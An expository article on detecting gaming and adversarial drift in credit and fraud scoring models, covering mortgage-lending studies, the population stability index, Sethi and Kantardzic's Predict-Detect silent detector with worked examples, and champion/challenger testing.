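# Silent detection models: keeping one model out of decisions to catch gaming of another

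## How scores are gamed and why ordinary monitoring can miss it

Lenders, card issuers, insurers and security teams use statistical models to sort large numbers of cases. A decision model turns what the organisation knows about a case, such as a borrower's income and payment history, into a score. That score determines whether a bank grants a loan, for example, or a card issuer blocks a payment. People who depend on the score have reason to learn what raises it, and some raise it without becoming a better risk. One proposed defence is a silent detection model, which scores the same cases but plays no part in the decisions. Few studies have examined such detectors in live use, so the case for them rests largely on related evidence, starting with how gaming gets past organisations' existing checks.

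American mortgage lending before the 2008 crisis is a well-documented example. In *Liar's Loan?*, Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014) studied all 721,767 loans that one large national mortgage bank made between January 2004 and February 2008. About 70 per cent were low-documentation loans, for which the bank accepted much of what borrowers wrote about their finances without checking it. Borrowers could qualify for a larger loan by reporting a higher income. Independent brokers arranged most of the loans, and their pay depended mainly on loan volume.

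Among borrowers who fully documented their income, higher earners fell behind on payments less often. Among low-documentation borrowers, those who stated higher incomes were more likely to fall behind, especially on loans that came through brokers. To estimate how much these borrowers had overstated their incomes, Jiang and colleagues used the documented loans to work out how income varied with credit score, age, neighbourhood and a few other characteristics, then predicted what the low-documentation borrowers really earned. Their stated incomes were on average 28.7 per cent above the estimate (the median was 20.0 per cent). The estimate is indirect, since nobody checked payslips, and it leaves out the self-employed, who may have innocent reasons for avoiding paperwork.

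The loans without full documentation were about as good as the fully documented ones on everything the bank could see, but they went delinquent 5 to 10 percentage points more often. Almost the whole gap came from differences that the bank had no record of. Jiang and colleagues think inflated income could account for about half of the gap.

### Gaming, drift and Goodhart's law

Gaming a model means changing its inputs, called features, without changing what they stand for. A borrower games a lending model if she overstates her income on the form, but not if she takes a second job, which raises her actual income and probably her ability to repay.

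Drift is a much wider term that covers any change over time in the cases a model receives or in how their features relate to outcomes. Most drift has nothing to do with cheating, such as the changes that follow a recession or the opening of a branch in a richer town. Adversarial drift is drift that people cause by trying to get past the decision model. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, give it three characteristics: only the malicious cases change; the change depends on which model the defender has deployed, because attackers study that model first; and the change is always intended to make that model perform worse. The attackers they describe need no inside knowledge, because they can submit test cases and watch what gets through. A broker who sends in hundreds of applications can learn what gets through in much the same way.

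A regime change is a lasting change in how features relate to outcomes, so that a model fitted to earlier data no longer holds. Gaming can cause one if enough people do it for long enough, but so can a change in law, technology or business practice that involves no deceit.

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the 1970s central banks set targets for monetary quantities that had moved predictably with the rest of the economy in past data. In a recollection that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart says that the oil shock and the property bust of 1973–74 gave good reason to expect such relationships to weaken somewhat. But he was struck that the breakdowns looked most extreme for the quantities that the authorities had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he said,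 in what he meant as a throwaway line, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Goodhart (2006) later used the law to examine the European Central Bank's strategy.

Goodhart's law is usually shortened to "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure", and people now apply it to school tests, hospital waiting times and credit scores. This version leaves out Goodhart's comparison between monetary relationships. The same shocks had hit all of them, and the ones under pressure broke down the most.

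### Late labels

The most reliable way to check a decision model is to compare its predictions with actual outcomes, such as default or confirmed fraud. These outcomes, called labels, are slow to arrive. Sethi and Kantardzic add that labels are often expensive because a human expert has to supply them.

The bank in *Liar's Loan?* shows how many loans a lender can make while it waits to see how earlier ones turn out. It made about 20,000 loans in the first half of 2004 and more than 154,000 in the second half of 2006. If it had judged each loan by whether the borrower defaulted within two years, it could not have judged a loan from December 2004 until December 2006, the end of its busiest six months. Early missed payments shorten the wait somewhat, and the bank did have records of those. Of the loans from the first half of 2004, 6.7 per cent had been more than sixty days late at some point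 in their first eighteen months, against 23.9 per cent of those from the second half of 2007. Yet the bank charged virtually no extra interest on broker loans. Jiang and colleagues give as one possible reason the lack of evidence, until mid-2007, that delinquency rates differed across channels.

### Outcomes only for accepted cases

Getting labels instantly would not solve the problem, because a lender sees repayment only from the applicants it accepts. Statisticians call this selective labels. How much it hides depends on which way people game the score.

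In lending, an applicant who successfully fakes his income gets a loan, so the lender eventually sees if he defaults. But it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, including honest ones whose true incomes looked low beside the invented ones. The lender notices that people with high stated incomes default more than they used to. Without outcomes for people below the cut-off to compare, it cannot easily tell whether stated income has become a worse predictor or times have become harder for everyone. The lender could fill this gap by accepting a few applicants at random, but doing so would cost it money.

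Gaming can be even harder to detect in fraud and security screening, because investigators mostly examine the cases that the model flags. A fraudster who learns to stay under the threshold drops out of the labelled data unless a victim complains. The model's recorded accuracy can then hold steady, or even improve, while the fraud continues.

Medicine has a close parallel. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a hospital model that warns of septic shock. Doctors tend to treat the patients with high scores, and the treatment changes the outcome. Only the untreated patients, who mostly had low scores, still show whether a prediction was right. Error rates from that group are biased, and a monitor that relies on them may raise too many false alarms or take needlessly long to detect a real decline in the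 model's performance.

Feng and colleagues find that the hospital can solve this problem by tracking how outcomes relate to the score among untreated patients, instead of tracking overall accuracy. This works if no unrecorded factor affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, or if such factors bias the results by the same amount throughout. A lender could use the same method if its unrecorded reasons for accepting people stay the same from year to year.

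### Stable inputs with a changed meaning

Organisations also monitor the features themselves, which needs no labels at all. A common measure in banking is the population stability index. An analyst divides a feature into bands and compares the share of cases in each band now with the share when developers built the model. With *e* for the earlier share and *a* for the present one, the index adds up one term per band:

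PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Each band's term is zero if its share has not changed and positive if the share has risen or fallen, so a larger index means a larger shift. The formula does not include outcomes.

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants a year in three income bands: 300 low, 500 middle and 200 high. It accepts everyone in the high band, and 3 per cent of them default. Then 20 low earners claim high incomes, and 30 per cent of them default. The bands' shares of applicants move from 30, 50 and 20 per cent to 28, 50 and 22 per cent. The population stability index is (−0.02) × ln(0.28/0.30) + 0.02 × ln(0.22/0.20), or about 0.003.

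| What happened | Shares (low / middle / high) | PSI | Defaults in the high band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 / 50 / 20 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 20 low earners claim high incomes | 28 / 50 / 22 | 0.003 | 5.5% |
| 20 fakers arrive as 20 real high earners leave | 30 / 50 / 20 | 0 | 5.7% |
| The lender opens in a richer town; nobody lies | 20 / 50 / 30 | 0.081 | 3.0% |

Defaults in the best band nearly double while the index barely moves, or does not move at all, because the index can't detect that a stated high income now means something different. The honest change in the last row produces a reading about 25 times as large as the first batch of fakers does. The index would catch cruder faking, and would have jumped if a third of the low earners had inflated their incomes.

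Sethi and Kantardzic make the opposite criticism of monitors of this kind, that they react to any change in the inputs, even one that doesn't affect the model's performance. The false alarms waste labelling effort and reduce trust. Missed gaming and false alarms both occur because the monitors ignore outcomes, and the false alarms can lead to more missed gaming, since a lender that has investigated a dozen harmless shifts is likely to raise its alarm threshold.

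A feature can also stop being informative without anyone saying anything false. Lenders used to be able to learn something about an applicant from careful writing in a loan application. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* uses past data from the American lending platform Prosper to examine what happens once applicants can get careful writing from ChatGPT. It reports that the use of language models significantly changes how credit is allocated.

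### The default models that failed

*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) is the most thorough study of a score losing its meaning. It concerns subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit records) and the growth of securitisation, in which a lender sells its loans to investors, who then bear the losses. The figures below come from an earlier draft (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) and may differ in places from the published ones.

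Lenders securitised about 30 per cent of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85 per cent in 2006. Rajan and colleagues studied securitised loans from 1997 to 2006, using data that the vendor estimated to cover more than 90 per cent of such loans as of 2006. They fitted a default model to the loans from 1997–2000, when securitisation was low. The model used the features investors could see: the borrower's credit score (FICO), loan size relative to the house's value, interest rate, loan type and whether the borrower had documented income and assets. They then froze the model and used it to predict which loans from 2001 to 2006 would default within two years.

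The model predicted too few defaults in every year, and the shortfall grew. It predicted that about 6 per cent of loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9 per cent did. For loans made in 2006, its prediction was 25.5 percentage points too low. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits. From 2003 onwards, they were also larger for low-documentation loans than for fully documented ones.

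Falling house prices explain part of the shortfall. Refitting the model each year on all earlier loans cut the 2006 shortfall to 15.1 points, and adding the later path of house prices in each state, which no forecaster could have known, cut it to 6.1. The same two steps cut the 2005 shortfall from 14.7 points to 8.3 and then 4.9. But the national price index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007, so falling prices cannot explain the errors on loans from 2004 and before. When Rajan and colleagues ran the test entirely within the earlier period, predicting the outcomes of low-documentation loans of 1999 and 2000 from earlier ones, the average error was close to zero.

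Their own explanation depends on what information lenders chose to collect. Hard information, such as a credit score, goes on the form and stays with the loan when the lender sells it. Soft information is what a loan officer learns from dealing with the borrower. University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives job security and upcoming large expenses as examples. Soft information costs money to collect, and investors won't pay for it because they can't verify it.

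A simplified version of their model shows when lending to a bad borrower becomes profitable. Let α be the chance that the lender sells a given loan. Suppose, using invented figures, that a borrower whom the loan officer knows to be bad costs the lender 3 if it keeps the loan and earns it 2 if investors buy the loan at the price of a good one. Lending to him is profitable when 2α is greater than 3(1 − α), or when α is above 0.6. A lender that sells 35 per cent of its loans, roughly the average in 1997–2000, therefore turns him away, while one that sells 70 per cent, roughly the average afterwards, lends to him. Investors anticipate this and pay less for the whole group of loans. The lender then gains nothing from knowing which borrowers are bad, so it stops paying to find out.

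So a borrower with a credit score of 600 in 2006 was, on average, worse than one with the same score in 1998, because in 1998 loan officers had already turned away some of the worst applicants with that score. This is a regime change in the strict sense, and it breaks the condition that Feng and colleagues set for relying on accepted cases, since the unrecorded reasons for acceptance had changed. Rajan and colleagues call their result a Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that relationships estimated from past data fail when people change their behaviour. They add that using more historical data does not solve the problem and can do harm by mixing data from different regimes.

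Monitoring the inputs would have given mixed signals. The average credit score of subprime borrowers rose from 611 to 636 over the period, which suggested lower risk, but deposits shrank and low-documentation loans rose from about 25 to about 45 per cent of the total, which suggested higher risk. None of these changes would have shown an analyst that the same score now meant a higher risk.

None of this is evidence that borrowers faked their scores. Rajan and colleagues tested that possibility with a second set of loans, for which they could track borrowers' credit scores after the loan was made. A score inflated for the application should fall soon afterwards. Such falls were more common among borrowers with high scores, but faking would explain the pattern of errors only if they were more common among borrowers with low scores. They were also no more common among low-documentation borrowers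 than among fully documented ones. The lenders' conduct was closer to gaming, since they had reason to make loans that rated well on what investors could see and to neglect the rest, but they could do this without falsifying anything. If Jiang and colleagues are right about stated incomes, there was also deliberate faking in the same market. A default model that starts to fail looks much the same whether the cause is faked data or lenders neglecting what investors can't see.

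One sign of the change was visible without default data. In 1997 credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3 per cent of the variation in the interest rates that subprime borrowers paid; by 2006 they explained almost half, with the steepest rise after 2000. Loan officers had stopped adjusting rates for what they knew about the person. Nobody seems to have used this as a warning at the time, and it is easy to spot in hindsight. Still, it suggests that the relationships between recorded quantities can reveal a change years before the labels arrive, even when no single quantity shows it.

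A silent detector is a model that scores the same live cases as the decision model but does not affect any decision. Its only purpose is to detect change. It raises an alarm when the disagreement rate, the share of cases that the two models classify differently, leaves its normal range. It is used to check whether the decision model's score still means what it did when developers built the model, while the outcomes that would settle the question are late or missing.

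## The case for a detector that makes no decisions

Attackers can probe a decision model with test cases, but they can't probe a silent detector, because its output never affects an answer. Sethi and Kantardzic's Predict-Detect design uses this difference. It gives half of the informative features to the decision model and the other half to a silent detector. Attackers who imitate honest cases should then get the decision model's features right but many of the detector's features wrong, and the two models will start to classify their cases differently.

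### What attackers can learn by probing

Sethi and Kantardzic start from an example with two yes-or-no features. Every honest case in the training data has both features (1, 1), and every malicious case has neither (0, 0). In a payment system, the first feature might be whether the customer's device is familiar, and the second whether the amount is normal for that customer. Either feature alone would separate the two groups perfectly.

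A strict defender accepts a case only if it has both features. An attacker tries combinations until one gets through, and only (1, 1) does, which is an exact copy of an honest case. A more lenient defender accepts a case with either feature, so (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all get through. If the attacker settles for (1, 0), the defender can retrain on the second feature and block it. But a patient attacker will notice that each feature works on its own, guess that honest cases have both, and send (1, 1).

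Now suppose the decision model uses only the first feature, so it accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1). The attacker knows that the second feature exists, but probing the decision model won't show him that it matters. If he picks its value at random, half of his cases will be (1, 0), which the decision model accepts and a model trained on the second feature rejects. The two models classified every case the same way before the attack.

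*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) extends the example to any number of features. With ten features, a model that requires all of them lets through only one in 1,024 random guesses, but that one is an exact copy of an honest case. A model that uses a single feature lets through half of all guesses, and only one in 512 of those is an exact copy.

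The strict model is much harder to beat, but if it fails, the defender has no way left to tell attacks from honest cases. Sethi and Kantardzic call this data nullification, a term they credit to *Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013). They say it happens when attackers learn so much about the training data that their cases overlap with the honest ones. Retraining on the same features can't fix this, so the defender has to find new features and collect new data, which is slow and expensive. Monitoring without labels also fails, because the attacks look like ordinary traffic. Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that a defender should accept slightly easier evasion if that keeps attacks distinguishable from honest cases.

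Sethi and colleagues found this trade-off in simulated attacks too. They compared a tight model, which accepted only cases close to the honest training data, with an ordinary classifier that drew a line between honest and malicious cases. On a dataset of mouse movements by people and bots, 88 per cent of attacks got past the tight model and 99 per cent got past the ordinary one. But 23 per cent of the attacks on the tight model fell among the honest cases, where they were harder to distinguish, against 1 per cent of the attacks on the ordinary model. Both differences were larger on artificial data with two features. There, 56 per cent of attacks got past the tight model, against 89 per cent for the ordinary one, but 67 per cent of the attacks on the tight model fell among the honest cases, against none for the ordinary one.

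A defender might instead try to confuse attackers by adding noise to the answers. Sethi and colleagues tested this with a model that accepted each case with a probability equal to its confidence that the case was honest. The attackers' success rate fell by about 23 per cent on average. But when they submitted each probe five times and kept only those accepted every time, their success rate returned to within about 5 per cent of its level without the noise. Repeating a probe enough times averages out the noise, but it can't reveal a feature that has no influence on the answers.

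Hiding features did not keep attackers out either. When Sethi and colleagues left half the features out of the decision model, about 99 per cent of attacks got through on all five of their datasets. But a model trained on the hidden half accepted only 32 to 67 per cent of the same attacks, so the defender could still use those features to detect attacks and retrain. These figures are averages over 30 runs. Leaving features out did not change the decision model's accuracy on the training data for two datasets, where it stayed at 100 per cent, but lowered it by 2.0 to 4.6 percentage points on the other three.

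### How Predict-Detect works

The algorithm first ranks the features by how well each separates honest from malicious training cases. Sethi and Kantardzic use the F-value from analysis of variance, which is large when the averages of the two groups are far apart compared with the spread within each group. The algorithm then assigns the features alternately, so that the decision model gets the best one, the detector gets the second best, and so on. A random split could give one model most of the strong features. Some data have a natural split, as in a security system that checks both faces and fingerprints.

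Both models still receive every case in full, but while training each model, the algorithm replaces the other's features with a constant, such as zero. A constant can't help separate the two groups, so each model learns to ignore the other's features. People outside the organisation submit the same information as before and see only the decision model's answers.

Next the algorithm measures how often the two models normally disagree. It divides the training data into ten parts, trains both models on nine of them and counts the disagreements on the tenth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. The average of the ten disagreement rates is the reference, PD_ref, and their standard deviation is σ_ref. The same procedure gives a reference accuracy and its standard deviation.

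Once the system is live, each new case has a value Dis, which is 1 if the models classify the case differently and 0 if they agree. The algorithm keeps a running average of these values:

PD_t = λ × PD_(t−1) + (1 − λ) × Dis_t

Here λ equals (N − 1)/N, where N is a number of cases that the defender chooses. If N is 500, λ is 0.998, so each new case has a weight of 0.002 and older cases gradually fade. The average starts at PD_ref. An alarm follows when

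|PD_t − PD_ref| > θ × σ_ref

Sethi and Kantardzic set θ to 3 in most of their tests, so the running average has to move more than three standard deviations from its reference to trigger an alarm. An unusual fall in disagreement can trigger an alarm, as can an unusual rise.

After an alarm, the algorithm collects the next N cases and has an expert label them before deciding whether to retrain. If the decision model's accuracy on these cases is more than θ standard deviations below its reference, the algorithm treats the attack as confirmed and retrains both models on the new labels. Otherwise, it keeps the old models. The defender therefore needs new labels only after an alarm.

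Comparing models to detect change predates Predict-Detect. In *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) describe a 2008 method that pairs a model trained on all past data with one trained only on recent data, and reports drift when their accuracies diverge. This method needs labels to measure accuracy. Sethi and colleagues describe later work on malicious PDF files that needed no labels because it used a sudden rise in disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models that vote on each case. But the models in such an ensemble also make the decisions, so attackers can learn about all of them by probing. Predict-Detect keeps one of its two models out of decisions so that attackers can't probe it.

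### An example worked by hand

Suppose N is 10, so λ is 0.9 and each new case has a weight of 0.1. Let the normal disagreement rate be 0.05 and its standard deviation 0.06. With θ at 3, the alarm goes off when the running average rises above 0.05 + 3 × 0.06 = 0.23. (The lower limit is negative, so a fall can't trigger it here.) The two models agree on the first case, disagree on the second, and continue to alternate.

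| Case | Dis | Calculation | PD | Above 0.23? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.050 + 0.1 × 0 | 0.045 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 1 | 0.141 | No |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.141 + 0.1 × 0 | 0.126 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.126 + 0.1 × 1 | 0.214 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.214 + 0.1 × 0 | 0.192 | No |
| 6 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.192 + 0.1 × 1 | 0.273 | Yes |

The alarm goes off only after three disagreements in quick succession. A real system would use a much larger N, since three disagreements among six cases could easily be chance.

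The formula also shows how quickly an alarm can come and how large an attack must be to trigger one. With N at 500, a normal disagreement rate of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the limit is 11 per cent. If an attack raises the true disagreement rate to 25 per cent, the expected running average after *n* cases is 0.25 − 0.20 × 0.998ⁿ, which passes 0.11 after about 180 cases. A busy card issuer would get an alarm almost immediately. If the attack raises the rate only to 10 per cent, the average settles below the limit and there will usually be no alarm.

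How far disagreement rises depends on how common the attacks are and how many of them the detector classifies correctly. Suppose the detector rejects half of the attacks that the decision model accepts, which is within the range Sethi and colleagues measured. With the same limit, successful attacks would have to make up more than 12 per cent of all cases to raise disagreement by the necessary 6 points. A defender with a lot of training data may get a smaller standard deviation and detect smaller attacks. Even so, a few careful fraudsters among thousands of honest customers could go unnoticed.

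### Tests against simulated attacks

The usual drift datasets were unsuitable for testing Predict-Detect because adversarial drift depends on which model the attackers face. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore wrote their own simulator and applied it to four datasets: an artificial one with ten features, the mouse movements, a set of phishing and legitimate web pages, and a standard dataset for telling the digits 0 and 8 apart. The datasets range from 500 to 11,055 records.

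The simulated attacker starts from one case and submits variations on it as probes, recording whether the decision model accepts or rejects each one. It then trains its own ensemble on these results and discards any probe on which the ensemble's vote is too close. The remaining probes are the most likely to resemble honest cases in every respect that the decision model's responses can reveal. The attacker blends these probes and adds small random changes to generate many varied attacks.

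In the main test, each stream contained 20,000 cases, half of them malicious. The attacker probed the decision model from case 1,000 to case 10,000, hiding the probes among ordinary malicious cases, then launched the attack. N was 500, and the results are averages over ten runs. For comparison, Sethi and Kantardzic included a defender who never responds and one who immediately gets the true label of every case, which no real organisation could get.

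They also included their own method from the 2017 paper, Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3). MD3 tracks how many cases fall in a model's margin, the region where the model is least certain. In an ensemble, a case counts as uncertain if the winning side has no more than about three-quarters of the votes. MD3 ignores changes in the inputs that leave the model as certain as before, so it raised far fewer false alarms than monitors that track only the features. In the 2017 tests, it performed about as well as a detector with full labels.

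| Response to a single attack | Share of cases labelled | Artificial data | Mouse movements | Phishing | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 74.2 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| MD3 | 0% | 74.2 | 73.9 | 68.5 | 71.7 |
| Predict-Detect, same feature split | 2.5–5% | 85.4 | 97.4 | 90.1 | 91.8 |
| Predict-Detect, new feature split | 2.5% | 93.7 | 96.5 | 91.3 | 92.9 |
| Full labelling | 100% | 95.7 | 97.7 | 93.8 | 95.6 |

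The last four columns give percentage accuracy over the whole stream. Without a response, accuracy is close to that expected of a model that works well until the attack and then accepts nearly everything, since the later cases are half honest and half malicious.

MD3 missed the attack on all four datasets, so it never requested a label, and its accuracy was no better than that of the defender who did nothing. Predict-Detect found the attack every time, and its accuracy came within 3.3 percentage points of full labelling on average. A labelling share of 2.5 per cent means it requested a single batch of 500 labels. Where the share was higher, some of the extra labels were requested because of false alarms.

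This is good evidence that a model the attacker hasn't probed can still detect him when he avoids a decision model's uncertain region. The comparison between the two detectors was less fair, because the attacker deliberately discarded probes that would split an ensemble, and MD3 counts those splits. He did nothing to avoid disagreement between a decision model and a hidden one. Sethi and Kantardzic would answer that he can't target the hidden model in the same way, because he has no information about it. That holds for their simulated attacker, who learned only from accept and reject answers.

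Predict-Detect also stayed accurate under repeated attacks. In longer streams of 100,000 cases, an attacker went through five rounds of probing the decision model and then attacking it, with each new round aimed at the retrained model. Average accuracy across the four datasets was 53.4 per cent with no response to the attacks and 61.3 per cent with MD3, which detected two of the five attacks on two datasets and none on the other two. Predict-Detect averaged 92.2 per cent when it kept its original split of the features and 93.9 per cent when it made a new split after each attack, compared with 95.8 per cent for full labelling. It used labels for 5 to 7 per cent of cases.

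### How many features to hide, and which cases to label

An organisation that gives half of its best features to a detector makes its everyday decisions with the other half. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore tested whether hiding fewer would be enough, using splits that hid 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the important features. On three of the datasets, accuracy over the stream was at most two percentage points higher with 10 per cent hidden than with 50 per cent. On the artificial data, hiding 10 per cent instead of 50 raised accuracy from 88 to 96 per cent if the defender kept the same split after the attack, but by only one point if the defender made a new one.

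The detector found the attack at every setting, but it also raised false alarms when only 10 per cent of the important features were hidden. Each stream contained one attack, yet it signalled two on the phishing data and three on the digits. At 25 and 50 per cent, it signalled one on every dataset. Sethi and Kantardzic recommend hiding between 25 and 50 per cent. The lower figure looks like the better choice because it gave the same detection with a slightly smaller drawback, though only four datasets were tested.

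When attacks are rare, a random batch of cases may contain hardly any malicious ones for the models to learn from. Sethi and Kantardzic tried drawing up to half of the cases to be labelled from those where the two models disagreed, and the rest from those where they agreed. They also lowered θ from 3 to 1.5 to make the alarm more sensitive. In one test on the artificial data, 5 per cent of cases were malicious and the defender could label only 25 cases after an alarm.

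Random selection gave a batch in which one case in 25 (4 per cent) was malicious, while selection by disagreement gave twelve in 25 (48 per cent). Selection by disagreement also raised the models' F-measure over the stream, a score that combines how many attacks they catch with how many of their flags are right, from 0.66 to 0.84. Since at most half of the labels could go to cases on which the models disagreed, nearly all of those cases must have been attacks. Real data would rarely be so clean, although selection by disagreement also beat random selection on the other three datasets when 10 per cent of cases were malicious. It made little difference when half were malicious.

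So the detector can help even when the organisation doubts the alarm, by pointing investigators to attacks that the decision model accepted.

### Changing the split after an attack

After confirming an attack, the defender has to retrain, using either the same split of features or a new one. Using the same split keeps the detector's features hidden, but the decision model must keep using features that attackers have learned to imitate. With a new split, the algorithm ranks all the features again and redivides them between the two models, which usually gives a better decision model. In the streams with five attacks, new splits raised average accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points and avoided the false alarms that the old split produced on three of the four datasets.

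But a new split also moves some hidden features into the decision model, where attackers can probe them. In the two-feature example, a defender who switches from the first feature to the second lets a patient attacker discover that both matter. The attacker can then send (1, 1), which still results in data nullification.

Any defender who keeps changing the split will eventually expose most of the features to attackers. As a rough example, suppose a system has 46 features, as the phishing dataset does, and each split assigns a random half of them to the decision model. At the start, attackers can't probe the other 23. After one new split, about 12 features have never been in the decision model, after two about 6, and after five fewer than one. The actual algorithm assigns features by rank, not at random, so its numbers would differ.

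Sethi and Kantardzic recognise this risk but say they found no documented attack of this kind. Their experiments could not measure the risk because the simulated attacker started each cycle without anything it had learned in earlier ones, so the 1.7-point benefit does not take it into account. They advise retraining with the existing split first and making a new one only if the old features no longer predict well enough. This seems right for an organisation that faces the same attackers for years. A new split is less risky for an organisation whose attackers change often.

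The same problem weakens Sethi and Kantardzic's answer to a familiar objection from security. Kerckhoffs's principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, holds that a defence should still work when the enemy knows how it is built. They reply that they don't hide any features, only how important some of them are. But an attacker who found out which features the detector uses could imitate those as well. The split is more like a cryptographic key, the one part of a system that Kerckhoffs allowed defenders to keep secret. Unlike a good key, which is easy to replace when it leaks, the split gets harder to replace each time, because every new split gives away part of the next.

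### Conditions for a detector to work outside the simulator

Sethi and Kantardzic drew all the honest cases in their tests from the same records they had used to train the models, so those cases never changed and anything unusual in the stream came from the attacker. A real lender's honest applicants change over time, and some of those changes will make the two models disagree.

The normal range is open to the same doubt. It comes from random tenths of the training data, which all mix old and new cases, so it leaves out the ordinary variation from one month to the next. According to *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, Baqazi's course slides on a paper by Kantchelian and colleagues, the researchers divided malware into two periods with 60,000 samples in each, and concluded that tests of security models should respect the order of events and avoid random cross-validation. An organisation could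 follow this advice by measuring normal disagreement month by month over a few past years, provided it has good reason to think that nobody was gaming the model at the time.

Predict-Detect also depends on getting labels as soon as an alarm goes off. That is realistic for phishing, where an expert can look at a web page and decide, but much less so for credit, where nobody can know in advance whether a loan will default next year. A lender could instead check the incomes of a few hundred borrowers. This would have helped with the inflated incomes that Jiang and colleagues found, but not with the subprime loans that Rajan and colleagues studied, where the recorded facts could be true and still mean something different from before.

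Real attackers may also know more than their own probes reveal. Someone with stolen customer records can copy all of their features without knowing which ones matter, and employees or data suppliers may reveal what the detector uses. Sethi and Kantardzic did not test either possibility or try the design in a live system.

Later research has looked more closely at attacks on drift detectors themselves. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) shows how to construct data streams that drift without common detectors noticing. This supports the view that ordinary monitoring is not enough against a determined opponent, but it also means that a detector that worked on ordinary drift may still be vulnerable to attack. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attacks on malware classifiers and drift detectors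 in combination. They found that attacks designed for the classifiers work differently against the detectors, so a defender can't judge how well a detector will resist attack from how well the classifier does, and has to test both together. Neither study tested Predict-Detect's hidden features.

The most demanding condition is that each model must predict well from its own share of the features. Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on five security datasets, covering mouse movements, phishing, network intrusions and two collections of spam. When they divided the features between two models, the weaker one was between 92.1 and 99.8 per cent accurate, depending on the dataset. With three models, the weakest was between 88.2 and 99.6 per cent accurate. In datasets with hundreds of features, such as the spam collections, the features could be divided among more models with little loss of accuracy.

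A detector that predicts well can still miss gaming if its features change together with those in the decision model. A lender might put stated income in the decision model and the ratio of debt to income in the detector. A borrower who exaggerates his income improves both, so the two models' predictions will still match. Sethi and Kantardzic acknowledge that correlated features need to be split more carefully than by rank. For a lender, this would probably mean keeping everything the applicant states in the decision model and building the detector from information the lender gets another way, such as payment records or local wages. Jiang and colleagues relied on a similar separation to detect exaggerated incomes.

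## The case for champion and challenger models

Lenders were testing rival models and policies on live customers long before Predict-Detect. They called the decision model in use the champion and any candidate to replace it a challenger. A bank that already runs such tests could fairly object to paying for a silent detector, which can never improve a decision, when a challenger might expose the same problems and also fix them.

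### Origins in credit

*Time will tell*, by Thomas, Ho and Scherer, traces behavioural scoring to the late 1960s, when Fair Isaac, now called FICO, introduced a system for the retailer Montgomery Ward. A behavioural score updates a customer's credit risk from recent payments and balances, so the lender keeps making decisions about existing customers, such as whether to raise a credit limit, and each decision is a chance to try something new. FICO launched TRIAD, its software for managing credit accounts, in the mid-1980s, and FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management* describes TRIAD as one of the systems that put champion/challenger testing into practice.

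In an example from Thomas and colleagues, a lender randomly divides customers who have fallen behind on payments. It keeps its existing collection policy for most of them and tries a new policy on a much smaller group until it is clear which works better. The challenger here is the new policy. FICO uses the word just as broadly, to mean a different risk model, different business rules or a more aggressive effort to keep customers.

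This form of the test is a live split, in which the challenger makes real decisions for its share of the cases. FICO puts that share at under 10 per cent to limit the damage a bad challenger can do. The other form is shadow mode, in which the challenger scores live cases but the organisation only logs the results. In *Placing a predictive model in shadow mode*, the software company Pega teaches the procedure using an invented bank. A data scientist there has updated a model that predicts which customers will leave. She compares it with the current model on a fixed dataset, approves it and runs it in shadow mode while the team decides whether to promote it.

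Shadow mode is safer, but it doesn't solve the problem of selective labels, because the champion still decides who gets a loan. In a live split, the lender approves some applicants whom the champion would have refused and finds out whether they repay.

### One cycle, from candidate to promotion

A hypothetical lender makes 4,000 loans a month, of which 4 per cent default. It has a challenger model that might reduce the default rate to 3 per cent, and it wants to test this with a live split.

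It first has to decide how many loans the test needs. Zumel (2023), in a guide to such tests, explains that the experimenter fixes the error rates and the smallest improvement worth detecting, and the sample size follows from those. The lender might accept a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of one percentage point. With default rates *p* and *q*, the usual approximation for the number of loans in each of two equal groups is

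n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

which comes to about 5,300. An even split would therefore need about 10,600 loans, less than three months of lending. But the lender wants to give the challenger only 10 per cent of cases. By Zumel's rule, the smaller group must still reach the full number, so the test would need 53,000 loans and take more than a year to fill. That rule is cautious, because a very large champion group measures its own default rate precisely and the challenger's group can then be smaller. Allowing for this, the total falls to about 26,000 loans, or six and a half months.

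The lender then has to wait for the results. According to Thomas and colleagues, developers of behavioural scores usually follow customers for 12 months and often count those who are 90 days overdue at the end as bad. Customers who are less than 30 days late count as good, and developers may leave out those in between. If the lender judges its test in the same way, it will have the full result about a year and a half after the first loan. FICO's *Adaptive Control* acknowledges that the full effect of a decision can take months or years to appear, so it recommends testing several challengers at once.

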